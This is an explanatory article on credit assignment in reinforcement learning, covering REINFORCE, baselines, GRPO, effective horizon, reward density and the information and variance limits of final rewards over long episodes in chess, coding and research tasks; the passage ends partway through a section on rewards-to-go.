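# Credit assignment over long episodes: how often a learner must be rewarded in games, coding and research

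## What credit assignment is

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. The problem is clearest when the only reward comes at the end.

Suppose White loses a game of chess in forty moves. White may have played soundly until giving away a bishop at move 23. Or a harmless-looking pawn push at move 9 may have already exposed the king, so that nothing at move 23 could have saved the game. White scores zero in either case. Similarly, a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, might work on a bug for an hour and finish with the tests still failing. It may have misread an error message in the fourth minute and then done competent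 work on the wrong problem, or it may have found the fault at once and mistyped a variable in the last edit.

Researchers call one complete attempt at a task an episode, and the number of moves in it the horizon, written T. A move is a single decision, which can be a play in a board game, a token (one of the word fragments that a language model writes), or a turn, which is one response from the model together with what the computer returns. A final reward is one that comes only when the episode ends.

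Marvin Minsky posed the credit assignment problem in 1961, using chess and programming as examples. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) starts from his remark that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Minsky asked whether a learner that made a million decisions before winning could give each one a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only where the decisions were largely independent of one another. As a warning, he cited a program by Friedberg that generated short computer programs at random, made every instruction in a successful program more likely to recur, and took about a thousand times longer than pure chance.

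Richard Sutton used the current term in the title of his 1984 dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. Barto (1995) explains in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that Sutton contributed a "critic", a component that learns to predict future reward and can therefore evaluate an action immediately. The word "temporal" distinguishes this problem from assigning credit among the weights in a network or the members of a team.

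### The vocabulary on a chessboard

The state is the position on the board, and an action is a legal move. The policy is the rule the player uses to choose a move. It assigns a probability to every legal move in every position, and learning changes those probabilities. The opponent is part of the environment.

A reward is a number that follows an action. In chess, it is 0 after every move except the last, which earns 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end of the episode. Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a quick success counts for more. Without discounting, the return in White's lost game is 0 from move 1, from move 23 and from move 40, so the return alone is not enough to tell where the game went wrong.

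The value of a state is the expected return if the current policy plays on from there. Suppose White could replay the position before move 23 a thousand times, and won 550 of the games and lost the rest: the value is 0.55. Suppose further that after giving up the bishop White would win only 100 in a thousand. The advantage of a move is the expected return after playing it minus the value of the position:

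$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of position $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after the player makes move $a$. The bishop blunder has an advantage of 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.45. An ordinary developing move has an advantage near zero because it is about as good as what White usually plays.

If move 23 has an advantage of −0.45 and every other move has one near zero, it is fair to say that move 23 lost the game. But that is true only for this player. A queen sacrifice that wins for a master can have a negative advantage for a beginner who will not find the follow-up. Not everyone defines credit as advantage, either. Pignatelli and colleagues find that researchers agree on the informal idea of credit but measure it in several different ways. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that using a different comparison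 move, or a different policy to play out the rest of the episode, defines a different quantity.

In any case the learner does not have these numbers. It has one game and one result.

### REINFORCE: one result for every move

The simplest way to learn from that result is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The aim is to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy. The obstacle is that nobody can differentiate the result of a chess game with respect to a network's parameters. Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, sets out the way round it. The parameters affect the return only by making some episodes likelier than others, so one differentiates the probability of the episode instead. That probability is a long product of the policy's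 choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

where $R$ is the return of the episode and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ the probability that the policy gave to the move it actually played. Each gradient in the sum is the small change of parameters that would make that move likelier in that position. REINFORCE adds up these changes over the whole game, multiplies the total by the result, and takes a step. After a win, every move White played becomes likelier, blunders included. After a loss with $R = 0$, nothing changes at all.

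This is close to Friedberg's rule, but averaging makes it work. Bad moves turn up more often in lost games than in won ones, so over enough games the pushes on a bad move add up to less than the pushes on its alternatives. Williams proved that the average step follows the gradient of expected reward. Individual steps are noisy, though, and the noise grows with the number of moves. Williams also reported that the version for whole episodes was especially slow, and thought this unsurprising in a method "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

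A baseline makes the rule less crude. Instead of $R$, the learner multiplies by $R - b$, where $b$ is roughly the result it expected. For a player who wins half the time, $b = 0.5$, so a win pushes with +0.5 and a loss with −0.5. For a player who wins nine games in ten, a win is hardly news and counts +0.1, while the rare loss counts −0.9. The subtraction leaves the average direction alone. The probabilities of all legal moves in a position add up to one, so the gradients, weighted by those probabilities, cancel:

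$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

For the argument to hold, $b$ must not depend on the move the player chose. It may depend on the position, so the natural choice is the value $V(s_t)$. Over many games in which the player makes the same move from the same position, $R - V(s_t)$ averages to the advantage of that move.

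In a single game the improvement is only partial. Suppose White's value was 0.55 until the blunder and 0.10 for a while after it. The moves just after the blunder now receive −0.10, which is reasonable because the game was already nearly lost. The blunder receives −0.55, but so does each of the twenty-two sound moves before it. To distinguish the blunder from those moves, the learner has to compare the value before each move with the value after it, which requires a learned estimate of value.

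### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same task

Such estimates take a lot of computation for large language models, because the usual method trains a second network to produce them. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced that network with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the group's average score is the baseline. Each attempt is a rollout, an episode sampled from the current policy. The rewards can be as simple as those in chess. DeepSeek's models received 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

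Suppose a model makes four attempts at one bug, and the tests pass after two of them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Rollout | What the model did | Reward | Advantage of every token |
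|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ran the tests, found the fault, fixed it | 1 | +1 |
| B | Ran the tests, edited the wrong file, undid the edit, then fixed the fault | 1 | +1 |
| C | Opened a file, found the fault, mistyped the fix | 0 | −1 |
| D | Opened a file, never found the fault | 0 | −1 |

The last column is constant within each rollout, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) explains for rewards of this kind, so each token of the mistaken edit in B gets +1 and each token of the correct diagnosis in C gets −1. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

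The same multiplier affects some tokens more than others. A token that the model was almost certain to write has a gradient close to zero, so even a large multiplier barely changes its probability. Comparing rollouts also helps distinguish between actions. A and B began by running the tests, while C and D began by opening a file, so GRPO makes the model more likely to start with the tests and less likely to start by opening a file. If all four had begun the same way, their effects on the probability of that first step would have cancelled out.

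Four rollouts are weak evidence, however. Suppose the model has a habit that has no bearing on the bug and appears in each rollout with probability one half. One time in sixteen, the habit will appear in both successful rollouts and neither failed one, and GRPO will then reinforce it as strongly as a real insight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that practitioners often sample far more responses per task with GRPO than with older methods, because GRPO calculates the advantage entirely by comparing each attempt with the others.

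The size of the push depends on the pass rate $q$, the share of rollouts that succeed. Each success gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. If one of four rollouts succeeds, it gets about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58.

All of this is outcome supervision, which scores only the result of the whole episode. GRPO also has a form for process supervision, which scores intermediate steps too. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a token's advantage in this form as the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that come after it, so tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages.

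### Exploration and memory are different problems

When all four rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This is a problem of exploration, which means trying enough different things to find a success, rather than of credit assignment, because there is no success to give credit for. A chess beginner who has never beaten an opponent has the same problem. Credit assignment becomes the problem once the beginner wins occasionally but can't tell which moves led to the wins.

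Memory is easy to confuse with credit assignment because both span long stretches of time. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, a paper from the Montreal AI institute Mila, separates them with an example of two people and a safe full of money. Alice opens the safe today by recalling a passcode she set a month ago. She needs a month of memory, but entering the code is rewarded immediately. Bob opens the safe with a key he picked up a month ago and has had in plain sight ever since, so he has nothing to remember. But picking up the key earned him nothing for a month, and a learner in his place would have to connect the money to what it did a month earlier. Picking up the key is an instrumental action, which means it earns no reward itself but makes later reward more likely.

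*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023), the source of this illustration, measures the contrast by credit assignment length, which is the smallest number of steps after which the best action has led to strictly more total reward than any inferior one. If the only reward comes at the end, that length is the whole horizon.

Ni and colleagues then built two nearly identical mazes. In each, an agent walks down a corridor to a junction and turns towards one of two goals. Small penalties for falling behind schedule keep it moving, and reaching the right goal earns a reward of 1. The agent can find out which goal is right by visiting a spot called the oracle. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts on the oracle, so it only has to remember what it saw. In the Active T-Maze, the oracle is one step to the left of the start, and the agent must learn to take that step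 even though it is rewarded for doing so only at the far end.

Agents built on a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, solved the passive maze at every length tested, from 50 to 1,500 steps. Agents built on an older design, the LSTM, did no better than guessing at 250 steps or more. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. Transformers helped at around 100 steps. Adding layers also helped up to about that length, though four layers were no better than two.

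Ni and colleagues argue that neither poor memory nor poor exploration explains the failure. The transformers' memory had been sufficient in the passive maze, and in the active maze they still reached the junction, so they had explored the corridor. The evidence on exploration is a little weaker, because an agent can reach the junction without visiting the oracle on the way, and the detour increases reward only if the agent already acts on what it saw there. Some of the failure may therefore be due to poor exploration.

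The 250-step limit applied to small networks trained from scratch, not to learners in general. Mila notes that later research extended the memory record. Later work on credit has largely focused on the training signal, and Zhang's survey collects 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, for dividing credit for an outcome among the moves that led to it. By Zhang's figures, DeepSeek-R1, whose mathematics training used final rewards alone, writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on a hard competition exam. The difference is probably due to the starting point. A language model already trained on a great deal of mathematics can solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the agent in the maze had to discover both the detour and its use.

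## Episode length and reward density in chess, Go, coding and research

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, any move in the episode may have contributed to it. A chess player makes a few dozen moves in a game, while a language model fixing a bug can make more than a hundred thousand, depending on what counts as a move.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual length of a chess game as 80 moves, or 40 a side, and of a Go game as 150. The paper describes OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 actions per game.

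Language models' episodes vary more in length. Zhang puts a school mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and some competition problems at over 30,000. The usual test of bug-fixing, SWE-bench, uses real faults from open-source projects, and the agent's edit must make failing tests pass. Zhang cites one setup in which agents averaged 64 turns, while *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports medians of about 40 turns for one model and just over 70 for a larger one. Sessions can run much longer when a user keeps sending requests. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of such sessions, one of the longest contained 27 user messages and over 1,000 agent steps.

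| Task | Unit | Units per episode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | One player's move | 80 (40 a side) | Berner and colleagues |
| Go | One player's move | 150 (75 a side) | Berner and colleagues |
| Dota 2 | Action on every fourth frame | About 20,000 | Berner and colleagues |
| Mathematical reasoning | Token | 500 to over 30,000 | Zhang |
| Bug-fixing, average in one setup | Turn, or token | 64 turns, or 131,000 tokens | Zhang |
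| Bug-fixing, medians for two models | Turn | 39–42 and 70–74 | *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* |
| Coding with a user, one of the longest sessions | Agent step | Over 1,000 | *SWE-INTERACT* |

For research, Zhang gives a duration instead of a count: autonomous research agents run experiments over several days.

The figures for agents depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. When the harness study removed the planning component, the smaller model's median attempt fell from about 40 turns to 5, and 69% of its attempts ended without any edit, up from 28%. The larger model's median rose from 74 turns to 108. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) used a much simpler agent and found that most attempts stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and that failed attempts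 were longer than successful ones. Evaluators also limit the length of attempts. *TrajLong* (2026) allowed at most 250 iterations on SWE-bench and 500 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

### Tokens, turns and subtasks

Zhang treats mathematical reasoning as a series of token choices, because the model writes without interruption, and an agent's work as a series of turns, because the computer responds after each one. A designer could also count subtasks. A bug fix might then have three: finding the fault, editing the code and running the tests. The same episode can therefore have a horizon of 3 subtasks, 64 turns or 131,000 tokens.

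For the simplest learning rule, this choice changes nothing. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add up:

$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{turn}) = \sum_{\text{tokens in the turn}} \log \pi_\theta(\text{token})$$

REINFORCE multiplies every term by the same result, so it makes the same update whether the sum runs over turns or over tokens. The unit matters when a method gives different moves different credit. Judging 64 turns takes much less work than judging 131,000 tokens, but one score per turn cannot separate a correct diagnosis from a mistyped command in the same response. OpenAI Five's designers faced a similar choice, since the same game would have had 81,000 moves if the system had acted on every frame.

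### Effective horizon

This count is a poor guide to difficulty because it depends so much on the unit. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proposed another measure, the effective horizon, in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. It is roughly how many moves ahead a learner must search exhaustively if it plays out the rest of each episode at random.

They define it through a deliberately simple algorithm. From the first position, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of the next $k$ moves. It plays each sequence $m$ times, finishes each episode with random moves, and averages the returns. Then it keeps the first move of the best sequence and does the same from the next position. With $A$ actions available at each move, the total number of moves played is

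$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

The effective horizon $H$ is the smallest exponent $k + \log_A m$ that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy, where $A$ is the number of actions, $k$ is the number of moves it looks ahead, and $m$ is the number of random continuations it samples. If there are three actions, and looking one move ahead with 27 random continuations is enough, then $H = 1 + \log_3 27 = 4$, whether the episode has 50 moves or 5,000.

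$H$ can be as large as $T$. If exactly one sequence of moves earns a reward, as with the combination of a safe, random play almost never finds it and $H$ is about $T$. If instead every correct move earns a point until the first mistake, a correct first move raises the average score, and $H$ falls to about 1. When Laidlaw and colleagues withheld all the points until the end of the episode, $H$ was still about 1. The algorithm adds up the rewards of the whole episode before it compares moves, so the delay doesn't affect the comparison.

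This challenges the idea that a long episode needs rewards along the way, but the final reward in that example counts correct moves. If the learner received 1 for getting all $T$ moves right and 0 otherwise, the task would be equivalent to the safe example.

In the first 50 moves of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, $H$ is at most 10.2. A task with 50 moves and three actions could take about $10^{25}$ steps of play to solve in the worst case, but two standard algorithms solved this one in under 1.5 million. Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the comparison on 155 game environments with horizons of 10 to 200 moves. Where PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, found the best policy, the number of steps it took had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the bound based on $H$ and 0.24 with the worst-case bound, which uses only the number of moves $T$ and the number of actions $A$.

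The effective horizon also depends on how the learner plays at the start. In 82 of the environments, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced random play with a policy already trained on human data or on similar environments, and the new value of $H$ predicted how much that head start helped PPO. A language model has a similar head start, so its token counts probably overstate how hard its tasks are to learn. Nobody can check this directly for a coding agent, because calculating $H$ requires a complete table of states and outcomes. The 155 environments were also deterministic, but a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to environments with random events. $H$ also doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one.

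### Two readings of the claim

Reward density is the number of informative reward signals per move, or $n/T$ for an episode with $n$ signals and $T$ moves. If the only reward comes at the end, the density is $1/T$, which is 1/40 for a chess player, 1/75 for a Go player, and either 1/64 or 1/131,000 for the average bug fix, depending on what counts as a move. OpenAI Five would have had one signal in 20,000 actions, but its designers added rewards for events during the game and considered them important to its success.

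The claim that longer episodes need more reward signals can mean more signals per episode or more signals per turn. Suppose a 64-turn bug fix gets one signal, from the tests, and a 1,000-turn coding session gets five. The session has more signals per episode, but their density is lower, at one per 200 turns instead of one per 64. Keeping the density the same would take about 16 signals, and raising it would take more. So an experiment in which a few checkpoints help on a long project supports the claim about signals per episode, but doesn't show whether density has to rise or even stay the same.

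### Rewards without information

The word "informative" in the definition matters because a reward can be frequent without helping the learner. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) gives the example of adding the same constant to the reward for every move in a task with rare rewards. The learner then receives a non-zero reward at every step, but the best policy is unchanged and no easier to find. This assumes that all episodes have the same length. In chess, where game length varies, a bonus of 0.01 per move would do harm by rewarding players for prolonging the game.

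Learning requires returns that vary with the action. Arumugam and colleagues measure this with

$$I(A;Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\, p(Z \mid s,a) \,\|\, p(Z \mid s) \,\big) \right]$$

Here $Z$ is the return, $p(Z \mid s)$ is the forecast of the return from state $s$ under the current policy, and $p(Z \mid s,a)$ is the forecast after the learner chooses action $a$. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the choice shifts the forecast, in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The advantage compares only the averages of the two forecasts.

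The blunder that lost White's bishop cut White's chance of winning from 55% to 10%, a shift worth 0.65 bits. But if White blunders there only one time in twenty, and all the other moves are equally good, the average shift over White's choices is about 0.03 bits.

Arumugam and colleagues call a task information-sparse if this average, taken over the states the learner visits, is below a small threshold for every policy the learner might start with. A typical case is a large maze with a reward only at the exit. A learner that wanders at random almost never gets out, so nearly every action leads to a return of zero. Rewarding it for getting closer to the exit makes the rewards frequent and informative. They also define some related measures, but leave open how to build any of this into a learning algorithm.

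By this definition, a task with a single final reward is not necessarily information-sparse. If a coding agent already fixes half the bugs it attempts, and running the tests first raises its chances, the final reward provides information about that choice from the start of training.

### How much information a pass or fail can carry

There is a limit to that information, however. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so rarer events carry more. If an agent passes with probability $q$, a pass carries $-\log_2 q$ bits and a fail $-\log_2(1-q)$. The average over many attempts is the entropy of the result:

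$$h(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

| Pass rate | Bits in a pass | Bits in a fail | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

A pass/fail result can carry at most one bit on average, at a pass rate of 50%, which is one reason to train on tasks near that rate. At a pass rate of 1%, a hundred attempts carry about 8 bits in total, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the one expected success. The limit for a single result, $h(q)$, depends on the pass rate $q$ but not on the length of the episode. A game of chess and a three-day research project with the same pass rate therefore have the same limit, and an episode of $T$ moves has a limit of $h(q)/T$ per move.

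The learner receives only a bit from the result, even though the gradient has an entry for every parameter in the model. *sft v rl* (2025) and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) each prove this. The learner could have calculated the gradient of the episode's log-probability before anyone ran the tests. The result only determines the number that multiplies this gradient, so all the update's information about what counts as success comes from that number.

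The proofs apply to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO. Thinking Machines notes that other algorithms could learn much more from each episode, for example by training the model to predict what it will observe next. A coding agent trained this way could learn from every error message, even if it never fixed the bug.

When a task has a single correct answer, the information from repeated attempts grows at most logarithmically with the number of attempts. If the model makes $K$ attempts, it gives at most $K$ different answers, and either one of them is correct or none is. *sft v rl* shows that because there are at most $K+1$ possibilities, the whole group carries at most $\log_2(K+1)$ bits. For 32 attempts, that is about 5 bits.

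Scoring every move increases the maximum information an episode's rewards can provide. If each of $T$ moves is scored as right or wrong, that maximum is $T$ bits, reached only if both scores are equally likely for every move and no score can be predicted from the others.

### The comparison with pretraining

Language models get far more information from pretraining than from reinforcement learning (RL). In pretraining, they predict the next token of existing text and then learn what it was. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimated that a model can learn at most about 16 bits per token, which is enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model predicts text well, it learns about 3 bits per token.

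For reinforcement learning, Ord started with DeepSeek-R1, whose first version already used about 12,000 tokens to reason through competition problems. A pass/fail result at that length provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For longer tasks, he used tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that o3 wrote about a million tokens of its own per attempt, which would mean less than 1 bit per million tokens. He concluded that pretraining provides roughly a million times as much to learn per unit of computation. He also quotes Steve Newman, who says that progress would be slow on month-long projects because they provide only one bit of learning per month.

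Ord stresses that these are ceilings, and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. He also points out that the result need not be pass or fail. If an agent's score is the number of tests it passes out of 20, there are 21 possible scores, which carry up to 4.4 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits even from a very precise score. But in the example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a few bits were enough to reduce $H$ from about $T$ to about 1. The final score for a 50-move episode in that example has 51 possible values and carries at most 5.7 bits.

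The size of the gap also depends on how many answers are possible. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of $q$. Showing it the answer provides $-\log_2 q$ bits, but this can't be compared directly with the $h(q)$ bits from a pass/fail result, because the first measures one particular surprise and the second is an average over passes and fails. At a $q$ of 1%, the comparison would give 6.64 bits for the answer and 0.08 for the pass/fail result. At 90%, it would give 0.15 and 0.47, implying that the pass/fail result provides more information than the answer. That is impossible, since anyone who knows the answer can work out whether a guess will pass.

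A fair comparison uses the average information from both being told the answer and checking a guess. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of several files. With two files, each gives 1 bit, because a failed guess identifies the other file. With 100 files, being told the answer gives 6.64 bits, while checking one guess gives an average of 0.08 bits because a fail rules out only one file. The large gap at low pass rates is therefore real when there are many possible answers, but rewards only appear to have an advantage at high pass rates.

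Bits also differ in how useful they are. Ord's example of less useful information is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which a model has to predict during pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, makes this difference the main explanation for the success of reinforcement learning. Its author had accepted Ord's reasoning and was puzzled that models often improve sharply within a few hundred training steps, and sometimes within ten. The post proposes that a final reward provides very few bits, but all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text has no bearing on it. A few bits can be enough for a model that is already close to competent, but they would not be enough to learn a language from scratch, so this kind of training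 needs a strong model to start from.

Some of the post's evidence that the objective matters more than the number of bits is weaker than it looks. The post says that models learn less from imitating their own successful attempts than from reinforcement learning, even though imitation trains on every token. But the model wrote those tokens, and as *sft v rl* points out, the only new information is which attempts passed, so imitation gets no more bits per attempt than reinforcement learning does. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE is the same procedure, since it too learns only from the successes. The difference in results probably comes from how better reinforcement learning methods use failures and baselines.

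### How small an update is enough

If final rewards provide so little information, a model should need to change very little to learn from them. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this adds about 3 million parameters to train.

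A rank-1 LoRA did as well as training the whole model on two sets of mathematics problems with a final reward for correct answers. But in supervised training on example answers, LoRAs fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. Schulman and colleagues had expected this from counting bits. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the model had at most 320,000 bits to absorb. The limit of $\log_2(K+1)$ bits per group of $K$ attempts would lower that to about 50,000. Schulman and colleagues count 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, and predict that a small LoRA could reproduce the result.

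In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer parameters, only 13 (26 bytes) in a model with 7 billion. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked solutions, with the same 13 parameters, reached only 83%. Some of the gain may reflect better answer formatting, since the untrained model scored 88% on GSM8K in the evaluation they used for a harder training set. On that harder set, training 196 parameters produced 87% of the average improvement from full training.

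These findings also show that a model can improve with far less information than the ceiling allows. Training on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, which gave 90,000 results. The 13 numbers can store only 208 bits, so most of what the results could have conveyed was either redundant or unnecessary for a model that could already solve most of the problems.

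The success of small updates is weak evidence about reward density, because small updates seem to work with denser signals too. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a Stanford student report, Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using three signals separately: a final reward, a score for each reasoning step, and a signal on every token from a larger model. Rank 1 roughly matched full training in all three cases, whereas the denser signals should have needed a higher rank if their information had filled the trainable parameters. Rank 1 scored 55.0% against 55.3% for full training with final rewards, and 42.7% against 42.0% with a signal on every token. Training with step scores eventually collapsed, so the comparison there is of peak accuracy, 46.7% against 48.3%. But each run used only 1,600 attempts, so even the densest signal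 may not have filled a rank-1 update.

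## How noise grows with the number of moves

A pass or fail carries as much information after 1,000 moves as after 40 if the pass rate is the same. But the learner has to apply that one result to every move, including those that made no difference, so the update gets noisier as the number of moves grows.

Let $S_t$ stand for $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the push that makes move $t$ likelier. From one episode with final reward $R$, REINFORCE estimates the gradient as

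$$\hat g = R\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t$$

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Var}(R S_t) + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(R S_i, R S_j)$$

The variance of the estimate is its average squared distance from its mean, and the covariance of two terms is positive when they tend to be above or below their means together. There are $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so a chess player who makes 40 moves has 40 variances and 780 covariances, while an agent that makes 1,000 moves has 1,000 and 499,500. Suppose every term has variance $v$. If the terms are uncorrelated, the total variance is $Tv$. If they are perfectly correlated, each covariance is also $v$ and the total is $T^2v$. Going from 40 moves to 1,000 therefore multiplies the total variance by 25 if the terms are uncorrelated and by 625 if they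 are perfectly correlated.

### Jang's correction

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo as a private project, said in an interview (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*) that treating each token of an answer as a separate action makes the variance grow quadratically with the answer's length. He said this is why developers of language models treat the whole answer as one action.

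Jang withdrew the comparison in May 2026 in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026). With only a final reward, treating the whole answer as one action gives the same estimator as treating each token as an action, just as REINFORCE makes the same update whether it counts turns or tokens. The variance depends on the length of the answer, so counting the answer as one action doesn't reduce the variance. Jang now says developers score whole answers because they have no good way to score single tokens.

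### Linear or quadratic

Jang describes quadratic growth as the worst case, but under common conditions it can't happen. In any given position, $S_t$ averages to zero over the moves the policy might choose, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average update alone. The earlier terms are already settled by then, so on average the product of $S_t$ with any of them is zero too. Pang, Luo and Jin (2025), in *TIC-GRPO*, use this to show that the average squared length of the whole sum is just the sum of the average squared lengths:

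$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_t S_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\|S_t\|^2$$

If $R$ lies between 0 and 1, multiplying by it cannot make the sum longer. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the variance is at most $CT$, where $C$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of one term. Some covariances between terms may still be positive because every term contains $R$, but together they cannot make the variance grow quadratically.

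The result holds only for fresh episodes and a bounded reward. Language-model training often makes several updates on one batch of answers, so after the first update the model is no longer the one that wrote them. A common remedy is to reweight each token by how much its probability has changed, up to a cap. The reweighted terms no longer average to zero, and Pang and colleagues prove that this makes the worst-case variance larger by a factor of $T$ than with one weight for the whole answer. Wei and colleagues note that the standard bound rises to $T^3$ if the reward is a running total that grows with the episode. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) states that the variance of the returns can even grow exponentially with the horizon, but the variance of a pass/fail reward never exceeds ¼.

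He, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested in *VL Norm* whether gradient noise grows linearly with answer length in a real model. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer one mathematics question 128 times and measured how far each answer's gradient was from the average gradient. In the part of the last layer they examined, the squared distance rose roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

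That was one question, however. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that answers with the same number of tokens differed widely in an estimate of that squared length. Among answers to a single question, the longer ones often had lower estimates. This is probably because tokens contribute unequally. By the paper's formula, a token the model chose from two equally likely options contributes 0.5 on average, while one it chose from options with probabilities of 99% and 1% contributes 0.02. One token of the first kind therefore adds as much noise as 25 of the second, so a long answer made mostly of routine text can be less noisy than a short one with many uncertain choices.

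The noise also grows because the learner randomises every move, which is not the only way to explore. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, 2017) instead changed the network's parameters at random once per episode, played the whole episode with the changed network, and moved the parameters towards the changes that scored well. This replaces the sum of $T$ terms with a single term, so this source of noise doesn't grow with $T$. The method works less well when many parameters matter, and on most Atari games it needed three to ten times as much data to match a standard policy-gradient method. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, but cautions that longer tasks may still be noisier for other reasons.

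### Rewards earned along the way

In the interview, Jang was most wrong about rewards on single moves. He said they increase the variance, but they can reduce it.

A move cannot change rewards that the learner has already earned. Multiplying $S_t$ by those rewards adds nothing on average, so the learner can drop them and multiply each move only by what comes after it, its reward-to-go:

$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t\,G_t, \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

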